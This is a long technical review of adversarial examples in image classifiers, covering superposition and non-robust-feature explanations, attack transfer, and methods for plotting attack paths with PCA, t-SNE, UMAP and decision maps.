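The straight line from v_1 to v_4 is 1.95 long. The first 36% lies in class 1, the next 14% in class 2, the next 14% in class 3 and the last 36% in class 4. The stretches in classes 2 and 3 are each 0.28 long, so a step that moves the hidden point more than 0.28 can jump over one of these classes without the network ever returning its label.

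The stopping rule therefore matters. With small steps, an untargeted attack that stops at the first wrong label will end in a neighbouring class, unless it passes through the origin. If it continues, it may leave that class. As in the simplex, if the logits are large, an attack that starts slightly on class 2's side of v_1 moves in the direction v_2 − v_1. Here that direction has an angle of 115.7°, which is inside class 3's wedge, so the path crosses class 2 and enters class 3 after a total distance of about 1.56. In the example, this takes an L2 change of 0.48, and the true class is still class 1.

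At exactly v_1, the pulls towards classes 2 and 7 balance and the gradient points at the origin. PGD's small random start upsets this balance, so two runs from the same input can move around the plane in opposite directions.

Stevinson and colleagues also note that a targeted attack that follows their formula may enter an intermediate class first.

Adding constants to the logits would let the boundaries meet at several points, but still at most 15 of the 21 pairs of classes could share a boundary, because that is the maximum for seven convex regions in a plane.

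### Evidence from the small networks

On networks with six classes in two dimensions, PGD's changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the formula's predictions. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average was 0.92, while random changes scored about zero. This agreement is weak evidence that superposition is the cause, because the gradient of a linear network is always a combination of weight differences like those in the formula, whether or not the directions overlap.

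Removing the overlap is a better test. With one hidden dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. When Stevinson and colleagues kept two dimensions and added classes, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 fell from 100% for two classes to 88.1% for four, 75.4% for six and 56.3% for eight, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%.

The idealised plane explains the direction of this trend. Going from four classes to eight reduces the required L2 change from 0.29 to 0.11, partly because the wedges are narrower and partly because the attack can use more overlapping inputs.

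Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They trained another network to add whole numbers modulo 113. It represented its features at right angles, without overlap, but PGD could still fool it by disturbing the sine and cosine values it used for the addition.

They also use the arrangement of directions to explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Seven evenly spaced classes can be ordered around a circle in 360 ways, not counting rotations and reflections, and separately trained networks will rarely end up with the same order by chance.

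Correlated inputs leave a network less freedom in how it arranges the classes. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on independent inputs, on inputs where pairs of classes were active together, and on inputs where each class tended to be active with the classes numbered just before and after it. Attacks transferred between networks in 18%, 32% and 94% of cases respectively, and the networks' arrangements grew more similar in the same order.

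### A narrow layer in a CIFAR-10 network

To test a more realistic network, the researchers trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They then froze it and replaced its last layer with a narrow linear layer followed by ten logits. The middle column below gives the share of correctly classified images that kept their label under an L∞ budget of 0.01, and the last column shows how often attacks transferred between networks from different random starts:

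| Hidden dimensions | Clean accuracy | Labels kept under attack | Attack transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 61.7% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% | 44.6% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% | 42.1% |

The narrower networks were easier to attack, but narrowing the last layer explains only a small part of this network's vulnerability. Ten dimensions are enough to keep ten classes at right angles, but attacks with a budget of 0.05 still left only 10.5% of the ten-dimensional network's labels unchanged, compared with 4.9% for the two-dimensional network. Features may also overlap in the earlier layers, which the experiment did not vary. Some of the difference could reflect poorer classification, since a network with 54% accuracy probably has many correctly labelled images close to a boundary.

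The L2 results are less reliable. With ten dimensions, the L2 attack apparently left 42.7% of labels unchanged at a budget of 5, although that budget allows every change that an L∞ budget of 0.05 does. The L2 attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples. A likely reason is that its 100 steps of length 0.01 could move an example a distance of at most 1.

The ten classes had similar positions in the narrow layer across random starts, with related classes such as cat and dog close together. In two dimensions, an attack that leaves the cat region would therefore often enter the dog region first, much as ImageNet attacks often passed through related classes. When the researchers started from a transformer trained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%. The classes were then almost evenly spaced, close to the idealised arrangement above, and their order varied from run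 to run.

### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a rival explanation, in which attacks change patterns that help predict the class. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the paper calls a feature f useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both robustly useful and non-robust features.

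Their main experiment trained new networks on attacked images with apparently wrong labels. They altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network gave it a target label, then recorded that target as its correct label. A picture that people would call a dog might thus carry the label "cat". New networks trained only on these images, then tested on unaltered ones with their true labels, reached these accuracies:

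| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, target fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. When every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will classify real dogs as cats and do badly on the test. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the 43.7% must come from the small alterations. With random targets, however, the attack can slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, which could account for a small part of the 63.3%.

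Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

The explanation does not cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from attacks that use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarizes the objection as the claim that these features help only in supervised training, where the network learns from labels.

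### Evidence that could separate the explanations

In the seven-class network, the inputs that move a point from class 1 to class 2 are mostly evidence for other classes. Raising the evidence for class 3 does not make class 2 a better answer, so the attack works through the way the network stores the inputs.

Even so, the relabelling experiment could succeed on this network. For a fixed target, averaging the changes over all six source classes cancels the sideways parts and leaves a pattern proportional to v_i · v_target, which is largest for the target's own inputs. A new network could learn that pattern and use it on clean inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) similarly suggests that attacks contain overlapping combinations of useful features. The accuracy of 43.7% therefore shows that the changes carry information about the classes,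 but it doesn't show how the attacked network became vulnerable.

A cleaner test would use artificial data with both fragile and robust predictive features and vary the width of the hidden layer. If superposition is the cause, the attacks should stop working once every feature has its own dimension. If predictive but fragile features are the cause, the attacks should still work and mainly change those features. The seven-class task doesn't allow this comparison because it has no separate set of fragile features.

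Both causes may also operate together. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. Elimadi tested this on artificial data in which each feature was designed to be either robust or non-robust.

The evidence from trained image networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a ResNet-18, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which also uses sparse autoencoders, reports that adversarial training can increase the effective number of features while making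 a network more robust.

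## Drawing attacked images and attack paths in two dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues could plot their seven-class network's hidden layer exactly because it had only two dimensions. The last hidden layer of an ordinary image classifier has hundreds of dimensions, so any two-dimensional picture of an attack omits most of the information. Researchers usually make such pictures with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, which preserve different properties of the data, so the same attack path can look direct in one picture and roundabout in another.

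### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the plane along which the data vary most and projects every point onto it at a right angle. This projection is linear, so a straight path stays straight, and the same change in the representation always produces the same movement on the page. New points can be projected onto the same plane without moving the old ones. Distances can shrink but never grow, so two points are at least as far apart in the representation as they appear on the page, and may be much farther.

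PCA works poorly on the class centres of a long-trained network because they are evenly spaced. Ten such centres vary equally in nine directions, so no plane is better than another, and any two of these directions contain only 22% of the variation between the centres.

A two-dimensional drawing can make a path seem to pass through a four-way tie when it only crosses a boundary between two classes. Suppose four classes have centres A = (1, 1, 1), B = (1, −1, −1), C = (−1, 1, −1) and D = (−1, −1, 1), which form a regular tetrahedron, and each class's score is the dot product of the input with its centre. The straight path from A to D crosses the boundary between those classes at (0, 0, 1), where A and D score 1 and B and C score −1. The straight path from B to C passes through a different point, (0, 0, −1). Leaving out the third coordinate turns the centres into the corners of a square, with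 A opposite D and B opposite C, so both paths go through the middle, where all four classes seem to tie.

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) works from a list of neighbours instead of a plane. For each point i, it gives every other point j a weight proportional to

exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²),

where d_ij is the distance between the two points. It sets the width σ_i separately for each point, so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then computes similar weights from the distances on the page and moves the points around until the two sets of weights match as closely as possible.

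UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) works in much the same way. It measures each point's distances relative to its nearest neighbour and does not normalize the weights over the whole dataset. According to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), both methods try to preserve which points are neighbours, regardless of the original distances. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes its clusters tighter. On either kind of map, the length of a line from a clean image to its attacked copy therefore does not measure how far the representation moved.

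t-SNE can also mislead by exaggerating clusters or missing them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that t-SNE failed to show the clusters in well-clustered real datasets, even after reasonable tuning.

Attack paths are difficult to draw with t-SNE or UMAP mainly because each point's position on the map depends on all the other points. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) demonstrates this with a small MNIST network during training. The network had begun to stabilize by the thirtieth pass through the data, but t-SNE and UMAP still produced quite different maps for passes 30, 31 and 32. Redrawing the map at every step of an attack would move all the points, including those of unattacked images.

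### Scoring maps of attacked images

Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, measured how well these methods place attacked images in two dimensions. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and attacked the 9,276 test images that it classified correctly. The network's last hidden layer produces 512 numbers per image. They ran FGSM with ε = 3/255, and BIM with the same ε and ten steps of 1/255.

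Their third attack, by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works instead of the highest loss within a budget. It minimizes

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and c sets the balance between the two terms. A binary search looks for the smallest c that still gives a wrong label. In the usual version, f offers no further reward once the label has changed, so the image ends up only just across the boundary.

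The network's accuracy on the attacked images was 17.2% for FGSM, 0.5% for BIM and 0.0% for Carlini–Wagner. Steinberg and Munro rounded the FGSM and BIM images to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, but not the Carlini–Wagner images, because rounding essentially undid that attack. The original pixel values lie exactly on those levels, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a level.

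To score a map, they took each attacked image, found the nearest clean image on the page and compared that image's class with the label the network gave the attacked one. The POP-2 score (for "preserving output predictions" in two dimensions) is the share of attacked images for which the two agree. They averaged it over 100 random seeds for each method:

| Method | Images used to fit the map | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
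|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | Clean and attacked | 0.862 | 0.995 | 0.347 |
| t-SNE | Clean and attacked | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.214 |
| Parametric UMAP | Clean and attacked | 0.859 | 0.990 | 0.337 |
| Parametric UMAP | Clean only | 0.819 | 0.977 | 0.263 |
| PCA | Clean and attacked | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.197 |
| PCA | Clean only | 0.289 | 0.377 | 0.206 |
| UMAP | Clean only | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.120 |

The table's scores have two useful baselines. Picking one of the ten classes at random would score about 0.1. If the attacked points had not moved, each would lie on top of its original and only the failed attacks would match, giving scores of 0.172 for FGSM, 0.005 for BIM and zero for Carlini–Wagner. Failed attacks raise the actual FGSM scores slightly, but even if UMAP placed all of them correctly, it must also have matched at least 83% of the FGSM images that fooled the network.

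A weakness of most of the maps in the table is that they were fitted to clean and attacked images together. The attacked images make up half of the points and affect the whole layout, so they could form bridges between clusters that would otherwise be separate. UMAP scored 0.995 when fitted this way but 0.138 when fitted on clean images alone, so the good result seems to have depended on including attacked images in the fit.

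Parametric UMAP trains a small neural network to place images, and the same network can then place new ones. It scored 0.977 on BIM even when fitted only on clean images. A map fitted without attacked images can therefore place nearly all BIM images next to the right cluster, so ordinary UMAP's score of 0.138 must come from the way it adds new points to a finished map. Steinberg and Munro call this version of UMAP particularly unsuitable for the task.

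However, the map may not be the cause of a low score. A Carlini–Wagner image has barely crossed the boundary, so its nearest clean neighbour may belong to the original class even in all 512 dimensions, in which case even a perfect map would get a low score. Steinberg and Munro leave the low Carlini–Wagner scores as an open question. Computing the same score on the full representations would test this explanation. If that score were also about 0.35, the map would not be the cause.

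The same reasoning helps explain why BIM scores higher than FGSM. Later BIM steps usually move an image deeper into the wrong region, where its neighbours are less ambiguous, whereas a single FGSM step often ends close to a boundary.

A high POP-2 score has limits too. It depends only on each attacked image's nearest clean image, so it can't show whether attacked images mix with the wrong class or merely lie next to it. If all the attacked airplanes labelled "ship" formed a separate cluster beside the ships, each could still have a ship as its nearest clean neighbour, and the score would then be 1.

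### Where the attacked images land

Steinberg and Munro's UMAP map gives some idea of the positions. Clean vehicles form clusters on one side and clean animals on the other, with airplanes and birds connecting the two groups. Many of the airplanes attacked with FGSM lie in the strip between the airplane and bird clusters. Attacked automobiles spread fairly evenly through the truck cluster, and attacked birds scatter most widely.

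Steinberg and Munro compared the three attacks on airplanes using parametric UMAP, fitted on clean images so that the background stayed the same. Airplanes that ended among the ships lay at the left end of the ship cluster after FGSM and at the right end after BIM, so the two attacks seem to reach different parts of the same class region. The map does not show which attack moved images further into that region, because its directions have no inherent meaning and its distances are unreliable. Carlini–Wagner airplanes gathered just outside the airplane cluster, as one would expect of images that have barely crossed the class boundary. Some also filled an area above the cluster that held few clean images.

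Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to keep each attacked image connected with its original. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, 45 of them adversarially, and attacked them with three one-step methods. Their maps come from M-PHATE, which builds a graph of neighbouring points and then arranges the graph in two or three dimensions. Ismalej and colleagues added a link between every clean point and its attacked copy, with the weight

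exp(−(d/σ)²),

where d is the distance between the two and σ is the average distance over all pairs. On the two-dimensional maps, the attacked clusters shifted further from the clean ones as the budget grew, most visibly for the digits 0, 2 and 6.

They also measured how often the clean original was among the ten clean points nearest to its attacked copy. In the original 64 dimensions, it was for 87% of digits, even with undefended networks under FGSM at a budget of 16/255. On three-dimensional maps, networks trained on one of the weaker attacks averaged only 55% over the three attacks at the corresponding budgets. These networks had some protection, and two of the three attacks were weaker than FGSM, so the map itself probably separated many of the pairs despite the added links.

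The choice of space can also affect the conclusions. On the maps, these same networks had the least stable representations of the adversarially trained networks. In the 64-dimensional representations, under an L2 attack at the same budget level, one measure, the distance between the clean and attacked distributions, was too similar across the three kinds of adversarially trained network to rank them. Measuring displacement in the full representation and using the map only as an illustration avoids this problem.

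### Attack paths on a fixed map

Clean and attacked points show where an attack begins and ends. In *Coloring the Black Box*, Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019) drew the steps between them. They trained an autoencoder on the activations of a CIFAR-10 network's three fully connected hidden layers, which have 512 units each. The autoencoder compresses each list of activations to two numbers, which serve as plot coordinates.

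Once the autoencoder is trained, the map is a fixed function. A new image can be plotted without moving the others, which allows every step of an attack to appear on the same background. The map is also continuous, so a small enough change in the activations can't make a point jump. But unlike a linear map, it may stretch some areas and compress others, and a long line on the page may represent a small change in the activations.

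Pardo and colleagues plotted attacks on six test images, with each of the ten classes as a target. They call the method FGSM, but it resembles targeted BIM because it took 100 steps and recomputed the gradient at each one. They report a step size of 0.01 but no limit on the total change. If every step changed a pixel value by 0.01, the attack could move it across its full range, so these paths may go much further than those of an attack limited to 8/255.

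The paths varied from image to image, and some attacks failed. Attacks readily moved an image of a white car into the ship, airplane or truck class, but 100 steps didn't move it into the bird, deer, dog or horse class. Many paths also followed the same routes across the map. Pardo and colleagues suggest that certain activation patterns act as gateways to particular classes.

The shared routes may come partly from drawing the map in two dimensions. In an ideal simplex of ten class centres, all 45 pairs of class regions share a boundary. On a flat map where each class occupies one connected area, at most 24 pairs can, which leaves at least 21 pairs without a common border. A continuous path between two such classes has to cross a third class's area or pass through a point where several areas meet. Different attacks would then appear to pass through the same class even if the network never gave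 any of the images that label. Recording the network's label at every step would show which attacks actually passed through the class in between.

A second network estimated the classifier's error from a point's position on the map, and the attack paths crossed areas where this estimate was high. Pardo and colleagues propose detecting attacks by these crossings. However, a defender normally receives only the finished image, and by then a successful attack may have left the high-error area and reached one where the classifier is usually right. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with ordinary errors, since some misclassified CIFAR-10 images lie well inside another class's cluster and get a low estimated error.

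They also used such a map to show the effect of random noise. They took one handwritten 1 and added noise to it 200 times at each of several strengths, with standard deviations of up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. The points moved further from the original as the noise grew, and the network tended to mistake the noisy digits for 2s and 4s. A copy of the network trained with noise kept its points much closer together. So even random changes can move points in a preferred direction on a map, and a path plot needs to be compared with noise before its direction is attributed to the attack. This experiment doesn't provide that comparison, because the noise at the highest strength had an L2 size of about 8.4, far larger than most attacks.

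### Moving linear views

The Grand Tour, an older technique from statistics, slowly rotates the data in all their dimensions and animates the resulting flat views, so it doesn't rely on a single projection. In the example with four class centres, the two paths that appear to meet in the middle of the square would separate as soon as the tetrahedron turned. Each view is linear, so a viewer can tell whether a point moved because of the network or because of the known rotation.

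Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used the Grand Tour, an animated sequence of two-dimensional projections, to follow 89 handwritten 8s while an attack made a network classify them as 0s. They plotted the network's ten softmax probabilities, which place an image at one of ten corners when the network is certain of its class. All 89 images moved from the corner for 8 to the corner for 0. Some passed near the centre around the twenty-fifth step, and those images looked noisier than the others.

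At the centre of this space, every class has a probability of 0.1. An image that crossed directly from 8 to 0 would pass the point where both have a probability of one half, which is 0.63 from the centre, compared with 0.95 for a corner. The classifier must therefore have assigned substantial probability to other classes on the way for the digits that came close to the centre. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger do not say how many of these digits received a third label.

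The same attack looked different in the logits, one layer earlier, where the false 0s stopped near the boundary between 8 and 0, apart from the genuine 0s, and lay roughly in a separate plane. The difference arises because softmax compresses large logit leads. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives a probability of 0.993, and a lead of 20 gives almost exactly 1. These two points nearly coincide in a softmax plot, although the second is four times as far from the boundary. A plot of probabilities can therefore make an attack seem to end in the middle of the wrong class when it has gone only slightly past the boundary.

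When a path involves two known classes, i and j, a linear view can use w_i − w_j as its horizontal axis. The flat boundary between the two classes then appears as an exact vertical line, and a point's horizontal distance from that line equals its distance from the boundary in representation space. The vertical axis can be chosen to show other movement along the path. The plot shows exactly which of i and j has the higher logit, but a third class may have a higher logit than both.

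### Colouring the background with the network's labels

A decision boundary map colours the whole page by class, so that a viewer seems to see the boundary itself. Making one requires an inverse projection, a function that turns any position on the page back into a full input. The program generates an input for every pixel, runs the classifier on it and colours the pixel by the predicted class.

DeepView, by Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, is one of the best-known versions. Plain UMAP arranges photographs by their pixels, which may group them by brightness instead of by what they show. DeepView therefore measures the distance between two images partly by how much the classifier's output changes between them. It divides the straight line from one image to the other into n short steps, with points p_0 to p_n, and adds up

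(1 − λ) · D(f(p_(i−1)), f(p_i)) + λ · d(p_(i−1), p_i).

Here D compares the two lists of class probabilities, d is the ordinary distance between the two points, and λ was 0.65. By this measure, an attacked image can be far from its original even if the pixels hardly differ, because the class probabilities change along the line between the two images.

Schulz and colleagues drew a map of 300 CIFAR-10 test images for a 20-layer network and added one adversarial example made with the sign of the gradient. The example appeared in a small area labelled "car" inside the region for "ship", which they describe as a pocket. Inputs generated from positions around the example looked much alike, but their labels changed from "ship" to "car" and back.

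They tested the map with a simple classifier that used only the positions on the page. It agreed with the network on 96.3% of images, compared with 18.3% for plain UMAP, but this is less impressive because the distances already include the network's outputs. The background colour matched the network's label at 99.5% of the images used to build the inverse projection and at 83.3% of images kept out of it, so the colours are less reliable away from the data.

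Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, found that the inputs behind a decision map always form a thin surface, except very close to the training samples. The lines on the map show where this surface cuts through the real boundary, so one connected region of input space may appear as several separate pockets, as it can in a flat slice.

Wang and Telea could check this directly on a set of flower measurements with only three dimensions. They compared DeepView with two other methods, DBM and SDBM, on six classifiers. For a decision tree, one class region consisted of two separate parts, but only the DBM map showed both. The surfaces from DBM and SDBM were smooth and missed many data points, while DeepView's was rougher and ran closer to them.

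An attacked image will usually lie off this surface. The colour under its point then shows the network's label for a different input, generated by the inverse projection, and the network may label the attacked image differently. The flat slices that Paiton and colleagues drew through input space avoid this mismatch, but only for points in the slice.

*Investigating desirable properties of inverse projections and decision maps* reports that different inverse projections produced significantly different decision maps of the same model. *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* compared DBM, SDBM and DeepView and found that none was best in every respect.

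*First line of defense* (2024) plots 300 attacked images on a coloured map and circles each point whose label from the network differs from the class shown by the background. The circles show where the background is unreliable.

Another possibility is to move the surface. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to store, in 16 extra numbers per image, the information that the projection loses. A user can then pull the surface towards a chosen image with a slider. The paper's main application is editing photographs of faces, for example to make a frowning dog smile. Pulling the surface towards an attacked image might show the boundary that the attack crossed, but only if the method doesn't blur away changes as small as 3/255.

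### A procedure for plotting an attack path

Plots of complete paths through a representation are still uncommon. Durgule recorded every step of each PGD path but did not plot the positions. The following procedure combines the safeguards that the existing plots suggest.

1. **Save every step.** Keep the attacked image, its representation and all its logits at the clean image, at the random start if there is one, and after each step. Let the attack run for its full number of steps, and mark the first wrong label instead of stopping there. Otherwise the plot can't show whether the path goes on to another class. State the budget, the step size and whether the attack is targeted.

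2. **Fix the map before adding the path.** Fit it on clean images only, and keep some clean images back to check that it places new ones sensibly. PCA, a plane based on the class weights, an autoencoder and parametric UMAP all allow this. Ordinary t-SNE has no built-in way to add new points, and ordinary UMAP did badly at it in Steinberg and Munro's test. Then compute the POP score for the attacked images twice, once on the page and once in the full representation. A large drop between the two means that the map is losing the structure the plot is supposed to show.

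3. **Mark the predicted label at every step.** Colour each point by the label the network gives that attacked image, and never by the background beneath it. Circle any point where the two disagree. If a path crosses the area for "truck" without a single step labelled "truck", the plot offers no evidence that the image passed through that class. A large step can also jump over a narrow region, so it is worth classifying some images on the straight line between successive steps.

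4. **Plot the margin alongside.** Below the map, show the margin against the step number, with a line at zero. The label is wrong wherever the curve is below that line, however the map has bent or compressed the path. Adding the logits of the two or three leading classes shows whether the path went straight to its final class or by way of another.

5. **Compare with random noise of equal size.** A simple way to make this noise is to take the change at each step and flip the sign of every pixel's change at random. This leaves both the L2 and the L∞ size exactly the same, apart from any clipping at the ends of the pixel range. Draw many such noisy copies for each step and put them on the same map. If the attack path lies inside the cloud of noisy points, its direction on the page is not evidence of anything specific to the attack. The margin under noise belongs in the lower panel too.

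6. **Repeat with other seeds.** Change the random seed of the map, the starting point of PGD and, if possible, the network's training run, one at a time. A detour that appears with only one map seed is probably an artefact of the map, while one that depends on the starting point may be a real alternative route. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) recommends showing several maps together, so that readers can see which features change. It also warns that a map can be stable from run to run and still fit noise, so agreement between seeds doesn't replace the checks on labels and margins. Choose the images at random, and report how many of their paths show the feature in question.
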